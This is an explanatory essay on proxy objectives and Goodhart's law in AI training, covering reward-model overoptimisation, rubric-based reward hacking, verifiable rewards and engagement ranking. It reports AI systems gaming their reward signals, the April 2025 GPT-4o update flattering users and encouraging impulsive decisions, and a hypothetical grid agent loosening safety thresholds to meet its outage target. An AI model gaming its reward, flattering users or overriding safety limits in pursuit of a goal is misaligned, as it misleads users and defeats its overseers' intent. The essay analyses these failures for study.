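The finding about the ordinary law school model probably holds, because the AUC doesn't depend on base rates and is much higher for race than for any permitted outcome. The finding that the model trained to hide race fails is less convincing. Its AUC for race, 0.64, falls within the range for the permitted outcomes, so base rates alone might explain the result. The COMPAS result for age has a similar weakness, because even in the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, only 33% were under 25, which makes age the more lopsided outcome. The test would be more persuasive if it subtracted the loss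 of a constant forecast from the loss for each outcome before comparing them.

### Looking outside the dataset

A small amount of new data can reveal a gap that a large existing dataset does not show. If doctors examined 50 of the invented clinic's 900 undiagnosed patients, chosen at random, they would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one who was ill. Rarer conditions require more tests. If 1.5% of people have undiagnosed coeliac disease, as in the Finnish study, a clinic would have to test about 200 people at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and many more to train a model.

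Collecting new outcomes can be expensive. About 1,300 of the Spanish lender's randomly approved loans went bad, roughly 530 more than if it had chosen borrowers in its usual way. A court can't release defendants at random to improve its data, and a firm is unlikely to hire at random.

Expert review costs less, but experts who read the same records may be missing the same information. A doctor who rereads the notes of a patient never tested for coeliac disease may still not know whether the patient has it. Labels from a better source can avoid this problem. Petersen and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained skin disease models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, which greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours.

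For some goals, a team can check whether the model helps without using a label. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had built a model to pick out the "clinically relevant" parts of a medical record. Relevance is hard to define, so the team checked whether highlighting the model's choices saved clinicians time when they reviewed cases. The clinicians wanted to save time, but saving time doesn't prove that the model highlighted the right parts.

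A randomised trial can overcome the problem of selective labels, as D'Amour explains in his commentary on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants between loan officers who see a model's advice and officers who don't. Each group of officers approves 400 of its 1,000 applicants. Without advice, 60 of the borrowers default, and with advice, 40 do. Because the division was random, about the same number of applicants in each group would default if they got a loan. The officers with advice must therefore have refused about 20 more of these applicants, and they approved 20 more who repaid. The lender can work this out without knowing whether any particular rejected applicant would have repaid.

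The calculation assumes that a borrower's chance of repaying depends on getting the loan and not on who recommended it. It also applies only to officers who use the model as advice. If the model decided alone, the trial would only narrow the range of possible default rates, because the model might approve people whom both groups of officers would refuse.

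## Does stronger optimisation widen the gap?

A proxy can rank past cases well and still fail once people optimise a system for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of height and basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, but a club that drafted on height alone would sign some very tall people who play badly.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

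That claim is too strong if taken literally, because some targets stay useful. The important question is how the true value changes as a training or selection process optimises the score more strongly. A system may sacrifice something people value because the proxy leaves it out. Even a proxy that leaves nothing out will contain errors, and the highest scores tend to go to cases where the error is large and favourable.

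### Giving up what nobody measured

Suppose a school has ten hours of staff time to allocate each week. It spends *a* hours on test practice and *b* hours on pupils' welfare, and the true value of the arrangement is √*a* + √*b*, so the first few hours of each matter most. The school tracks only *a*. It starts with one hour of test practice, five hours of welfare work and four hours unused.

| Test practice (a, the proxy) | Welfare (b) | True value (√a + √b) |
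|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the extra practice uses spare hours, so the proxy and the true value rise together. Anyone who checked the proxy at this stage would have approved it. Once the spare hours run out, each extra hour of practice takes time away from welfare, and the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising.

The example is a small version of a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine raises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the machine will eventually bring the true value down to any level, however low, under two conditions:

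- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the possible states above any given level of value form a compact set.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The result holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the machine uses. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition if each attribute contributes separately to value and to cost. The extra value per unit of resource must shrink towards zero as an attribute grows, and the cost of increasing it further must never become negligible.

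The school fails the second condition, because welfare hours can't go below zero. Its final value of 3.16 is only slightly below its starting value. If the true value were instead ln a + ln b, neglecting welfare completely would be a disaster. The value would still rise at first, from 1.6 to 3.2, but it would then drop to −4.6 when only a thousandth of an hour was left for welfare, and it would keep falling without limit as that time shrank further. The harm an omission can do therefore depends on how bad it would be to lose the omitted thing.

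Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers optimise revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

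Teams usually choose targets from existing records, so the attribute they leave out is often one that nobody recorded. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a transport model that represents a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. A planner who optimises that model has no reason to protect anything else about the bus. The omission does little harm when the omitted attributes don't compete with the modelled ones, but a timetable that saves fuel may well make passengers less comfortable.

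### Why the highest scores contain the largest errors

Now suppose the proxy covers everything that matters but measures it with random error. A program writes several answers to a question, and each answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they have the same distribution and contribute equally to the score, answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2 and an average error of 2, so on average half of the apparent gain is real.

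Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal errors. With both averages at zero, it is

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the program writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will score about 3.5 on average and have a true quality of about 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The gap between score and quality is wider, but quality is also higher, so someone who trusted the score would be disappointed but still better off for having searched longer.

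Extreme errors can remove the gain. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are independent of quality and have a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the selected cases returns to the average for all cases as the selection threshold rises.

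For example, if quality has the same distribution but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, answers scoring above 4 have an average quality of about 1.1. The average falls to 0.3 for answers scoring above 10 and to 0.03 for those scoring above 100, because such high scores almost always come from huge errors. With the normally distributed errors, answers scoring above 10 would have an average quality of about 5. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this pattern, in which higher scores go with lower quality among the top cases, the strong form of Goodhart's law. Even so, the selected answers are no worse on average than answers chosen at random.

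Developers of language models usually try to control the problem by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every answer as often as before and grows as those frequencies change. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors in the score have heavy tails. A model could stay arbitrarily close to its original behaviour and still earn an enormous average score by very occasionally giving an answer whose score is far too high, even though its answers would be no better than before. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to move the model far from its original behaviour.

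They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to score new ones. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary answers roughly followed a normal distribution. Another of their theorems implies that if errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, stricter selection raises average quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. But training against reward models often makes answers worse, so they conclude that the errors probably depend on quality.

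In one example from Kwa and colleagues, a proxy is exactly right about every answer whose quality is above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre answers in between, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the very highest scores go to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of the selected answers approaches 0 as selection gets harder. It actually approaches 1, because answers near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest error to score that high, but harder selection still never finds the excellent answers. This proxy would also pass a test on "anchor points", the clear cases that Guerdan and colleagues suggested using to check a target, because it has no error on them.

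The effect of stronger optimisation depends mostly on how accurately the proxy ranks the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses proxies with errors in different parts of the ranking. If a proxy reverses the order of the best answers, results can look acceptable under light optimisation and collapse under heavy optimisation. If it ranks the best 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, results soon come close to the best possible as optimisation increases. Average accuracy on held-out cases can't distinguish these two proxies.

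### Measurements on reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised language models against these proxies. They did this either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With stronger optimisation, the proxy score tended to keep rising, while the large model's "gold" score rose and then fell.

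They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. When a program picks the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. By this formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it still held at 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d). Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

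Independent normal errors can't produce a decline like this. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes, because the proxy leaves out the drawbacks of extra length. Their gold standard was itself a reward model, so the curves don't measure any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they actually want.

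Researchers have found the same rise and fall in newer language models. Developers now often use rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger, far more expensive one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If the cheap judge were merely too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would not have moved in opposite directions. The stronger judge may also make mistakes, and these could change as the model learns.

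In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors from omissions. To measure errors, they took the criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied and calculated the share on which three stronger models all disagreed. With a weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. Many errors came from the judge giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

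The stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics omitted. Judges that used the rubric rated the trained model above the original, but judges that assessed the answers without a rubric rated the original higher. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so training did little to penalise saying too much. Under the stronger judge, the model also kept improving on HealthBench, an outside medical test, but HealthBench uses rubrics too and may miss similar problems.

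Some systems get worse almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on a test set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, while its proxy score rose. Training cut accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 changed the other way. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

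How much optimisation a proxy can bear also depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit on the true gain in a simplified model with normally distributed quality:

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

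Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation can't raise the limit, and more data raises it only slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data part of the limit by about 37%. In the experiments, the best achievable gain grew at about this rate. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. A large reward model supplied all the preferences, so the experiments, like Gao and colleagues', tested learning from a judge but didn't test whether the judge is right.

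### When the harm is limited

An imperfect proxy doesn't have to cause any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so the answer with the highest score is always the best one.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that true quality can follow only four patterns as selection becomes stricter: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. The theorem is stated for methods such as picking the best of n answers, whatever the relation between proxy and quality, which is too general. If answers are good only when they rank between the 90th and 99th percentiles on the proxy or in the top 0.01%, the chance of picking a good one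 is 9% with one attempt, 70% with 20, 10% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 100,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. For picking the best of n, the theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. In that case, a team with a small set of trustworthy judgements can look for the single best stopping point, as Khalaf and colleagues' method does.

Limiting optimisation can also help when the objective is badly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a capable AI agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. An incompetent agent would not have managed to reduce outages this way.

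They prove that a fixed objective that judges only outcomes needs a minimum amount of information about people's preferences to be safe for a very capable agent. The minimum is D/p, where p is the highest chance that any particular outcome will be achievable, and D measures how far the safe level of value lies above what an agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the safe level is 0.5, the arbitrary goal gives about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so supplying the information this way would take at least 2.3 million comparisons.

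The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but real preferences probably generalise much more widely, so a designer could manage with less information. They also prove that however little information the designer supplies, some proxy and some level of optimisation will do better than an uninformed agent, provided the uninformed options differ in value. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", doesn't provide a way to find the right level.

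More cautious scoring deals with some errors directly. Suppose one answer scores 4 on a measure where half of any score is error, and another scores 3 on a measure with no error. Their expected qualities are 2 and 3, so the second is better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to school mathematics problems, marking down answers that are unfamiliar to the scoring model. As the program generated more answers, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary scoring, but kept improving with the cautious version. This helps only with errors that the scoring method can account for. If nobody measured welfare, the school's score for test practice could still mislead even if there were no uncertainty in it.

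When a proxy omits a goal, adding that goal can help even if its weight is wrong. If the school optimised √a + ½√b, giving welfare half the weight it deserves, it would settle on eight hours of practice and two of welfare. The true value would be 4.24, about 95% of the maximum, and further optimisation would not reduce it. In a related approach, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same few. This reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

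People can also correct the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates keep increasing true value if each new proxy covers the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value. At the start in the school example, another hour adds value at a rate of 0.50 for test practice and 0.22 for welfare, so practice is the right target until both reach five hours. The proof requires a machine that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the machine might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

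For reward models, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that retraining the proxy k times over a given distance adds βd ln k to the gold score, if α and β stay the same. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so later updates add less than earlier ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows the decline but brings diminishing gains. The updates also don't reduce the part of the error that behaves like independent noise.

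Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy assumes that a person can see every attribute, including those missing from the proxy. The school doesn't record pupils' welfare, so the head teacher can stop at five hours of test practice only if somebody is checking on it.

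## Does new feedback data free AI training from the problem?

Companies that train general-purpose AI models can pay for data that doesn't exist yet, whereas a school may have no record of its pupils' welfare. These companies hire people to write and compare answers, and they commission environments in which models practise tasks. Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year. If proxies differ from goals only because teams must use whatever data they find, spending on this scale should remove the difference.

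The table lists the main signals, roughly in the order in which developers adopted them.

| Signal | What developers wanted | What they could record | What they optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | posts that people value | clicks, replies, time spent | predicted engagement |
| Next-word prediction | a model that does what people ask | text already on the web | the probability of the next word |
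| Paid comparisons | helpful, honest and harmless answers | which answer a rater prefers | a reward model's score |
| Thumbs up or down | answers that serve users well | the reactions of users who press a button | a mix of these reactions and other signals |
| Answer checking | sound reasoning | whether the final answer matches a key | the share of matches |
| Rubrics and AI judges | good answers to open questions | criteria that someone can write down | the judge's verdicts |

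### Clicks and what users say they want

Social media platforms commonly rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Users produce the labels for these predictions just by using the site. In Twitter's internal tests, the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. But if the platform wants to show people tweets they value, it is guessing from their behaviour which tweets those are.

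In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked that guess with 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, and its political tweets were more hostile to the other side.

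The obvious remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each person according to that person's answers. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. This ranking would therefore also fall short for someone who wants social media to expose people to opposing views. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so a platform with a larger pool might get better results.

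Platforms can log clicks automatically, but they have to ask users what they think of a post, so they rarely have that information. Milli and colleagues give this as the reason engagement remains the main target.

### Predicting the next word

Language models first learn to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in text from the web and elsewhere. Each word is the label for the words before it, so a page of 1,000 words supplies about 1,000 labelled cases without anyone labelling them. Such text provides far more training data than any other source.

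Developers also wanted these models to be useful assistants, but in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called next-word prediction "misaligned" with following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. One of their examples is a prompt, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts about other characters, which would be a plausible continuation of a web page of writing exercises.

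Training a larger model on the same objective would have helped less than adding a modest amount of new data much closer to the goal. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on human feedback, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning stage used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

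### What paid raters can record

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of many other prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to optimise the language model against it.

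Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Raters who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the training had not just fitted the model to the tastes of a few individuals.

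Much of the improvement came from collecting feedback on the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done. Researchers had already trained models on public collections of language exercises, which favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Raters preferred InstructGPT to two models trained on such collections 78% and 79% of the time.

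But the team still had to drop or replace parts of the goal that the contractors couldn't record. To measure harm, Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". This required raters to speculate about how someone would use the text, so the team switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. They also wanted to measure honesty, which requires comparing what a model states with what it believes. They couldn't observe its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true, and acknowledged that this covers only a small part of the idea.

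Ouyang and colleagues also could have collected training data closer to their goal but chose not to. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, raters put helpfulness first in the training data. In the final evaluations, raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the team describes as "what we really care about". Training on those priorities would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, and the team left those decisions for later work.

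A comparison also records only one rater's preference on reading the answers. The raters hadn't written the prompts, so they could misjudge what the customer wanted, and they never saw what happened afterwards. Pairs of raters agreed about 73% of the time. If raters were equally likely to disagree on every comparison, about one label in six would go against the majority's choice. Using several raters per comparison would have exposed such cases, but OpenAI usually used only one to save money.

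### Thumbs up, thumbs down and GPT-4o

Training on users' own ratings can still go wrong, although it should avoid some of these problems because users know what they wanted. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

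OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. Besides the ratings, this update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

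For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings get 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.74. If they get 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.76. Two changes that each add 20 points to the ratings' weight would both pass if the company tested them separately, but together they would reverse the ranking.

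OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, and it released the model despite the testers' doubts. The trial with users was hardly an independent check, because it counted thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things. It therefore shared a fault with the training data, much as held-out arrest records share the faults of the arrest records used to train a model of crime.

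OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement published that week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

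OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to block a release based on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would be closer to the goal than a thumbs-up but slower and harder to measure. The episode is good evidence that feedback can mislead even a company that has an enormous amount of it. It is weaker evidence about the ratings themselves, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no figures for the effect of each.

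### Answers a program can check

A model can flatter a person, but it can't flatter an answer key. This is much of the appeal of training on tasks whose answers a program can check, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an influential account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 attempts and puts its final answer in a set format. A program compares the answer with the key, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the model according to

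advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so correct attempts get about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, they have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that question. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.)

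With this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learned to exploit them during long training. This exploitation is also why true quality rises and then falls when developers optimise hard against a reward model. Using an answer key allowed DeepSeek to optimise much harder.

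The method also influenced which abilities DeepSeek improved. The first version was weak at writing and open-ended questions, where the company found it hard to build a reliable reward. For the finished model, it added rewards based on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use made the model more likely to exploit flaws in them. Programs can check software engineering work, but the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little of this training on it, and the model improved little over its predecessor in that area.

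Jason Wei, an AI researcher, generalises the point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "law" says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is most verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, and a program can check many solutions at once, within seconds and with little error, and rank them by quality. A new diet is hard to verify because finding out whether it is healthy takes years, though anyone can propose one in a moment. Wei expects AI to become much better at checkable tasks than at others. He also notes that nearly all popular benchmarks meet most of these conditions, so a developer who follows benchmark scores has a second reason to work on checkable tasks. The students who shifted towards predictable targets when they saw accuracy scores had a weaker form of the same incentive.

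Recent results in science give some support to Wei's prediction. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) notes that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The agents can do the calculations, and the best one solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems. But physicists must first build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation, so a checkable answer appears only late in the process.

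### Gains outside the checkable tasks

Training on checkable tasks would still serve the wider goal if the improvement spread to other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) call mathematics a "popular proxy task" for reasoning, since its problems are clear and its answers are easy to verify. They tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

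They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning with an answer key raised its average on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7 to 53.2. Training it to imitate another model's worked solutions lowered the average to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the style of solution. So the training method matters, and improvement in mathematics can spread to other tasks. But about 60% of the rise came from one reading comprehension test, and the score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. All four tests had answers that could be marked right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the model got better at tasks like writing a letter.

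Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this more directly. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and the kind of reward separately. The conversation score is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
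| No extra training | none | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | answer checker | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Conversation | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved models' conversation, but only to about half the level that training on conversation achieved. Increasing the amount of checkable data didn't help much, since a model trained on 46 times as many checked questions scored only 30.3% on conversation.

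The last row counts against a strict reading of Wei's law, because a model trained without an answer key improved almost as much at mathematics as one trained with it. The model trained with the key did better on the hardest contest problems, answering 14.3% correctly compared with 11.7%. The models were small and the training runs were short, and an exact check may matter more when developers optimise harder.

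The conversation scores also call for caution because an AI judge assigned them, and it may reward the same features as the reward model used to train the best-scoring copy. Yin and colleagues found that the advantage persisted on a second test that discounted length and formatting, but neither test measured whether the answers helped anyone.

### Errors in the answer key

An answer key can differ from Y* because people write it. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 physics problems and their solutions from specialists. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, was at first marked wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

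Chandra and colleagues were testing agents, not training them. In training, a faulty key would also reinforce the mistake it contains. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct, 3 contain assorted mistakes and 1 repeats the specialist's mistake. The program gives 1 to the attempt that repeats the specialist's mistake and 0 to the rest. By DeepSeek's formula, that attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9, while the 12 correct ones get −0.3. A faulty key is more misleading when the model is already better at the problem.

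The need for a checkable answer can also change the question. One physicist asked for the rate at which both fast and slow axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. A formula would answer this, but a program can't easily tell whether two formulas are equivalent. The researchers therefore added particular values and asked for two numbers, both for slow axions. This meant an agent could get full marks without treating fast axions correctly. Chandra and colleagues also found it harder to construct suitable problems in some fields than in quantum field theory, which has many difficult calculations with definite answers.

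These faults are much smaller than the gap between a thumbs-up and good advice. They are correctable measurement errors, since specialists knew where to look from the disagreement with Astra and could settle who was right by redoing the calculation. Such errors would be harder to find with a weaker model, because people would probably assume the model was wrong.

### Rubrics and judges for everything else

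According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), answer checking requires a correct answer to check against. For other tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, whose criteria can carry different weights. A rubric for a medical answer might give 5 points for identifying the likely cause, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent help and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets only the first two criteria would earn 8 points out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats answer checking as a special case, a rubric whose only criterion is that the final answer is correct.

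Rubrics can also improve training where an answer key exists. Grading only against the key gives full credit to a correct answer even if the steps were faulty, but a rubric can penalise those steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports work in which combining checked answers with rubrics did better than using either alone.

Creative writing is harder to break into criteria. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a writing model on the decisions of a judge that critiques two texts and picks the better one. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models trained on writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent text of low quality. The paper describes an attempt to learn a reward from expert writing instead.

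In each case, people still choose what to record. A rubric covers only what its writer thought of and could put into words. Even a strong judge can't supply the missing criteria, which was the problem with the medical rubrics.

AI judges also make it easy to produce comparisons that once required people. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. The company collected four verdicts on each pair, changed the order of the answers at random and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour answers just for being long. These are sensible precautions against known faults, but one model can repeat the same bias in all four verdicts, and discarding close calls removes the cases that are hardest to judge.

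### Is the limit a shortage of data?

An optimist can point out that almost every new signal narrowed a gap left by the previous one. Comparisons taught models to follow instructions, answer keys let developers reward correct reasoning that raters might have missed, and rubrics extended training to questions without a key. On this view, the early proxies were poor because good data was scarce, and the remaining faults will shrink as developers buy more of it. The GPT-4o update fits this view well enough, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and withdrew the model.

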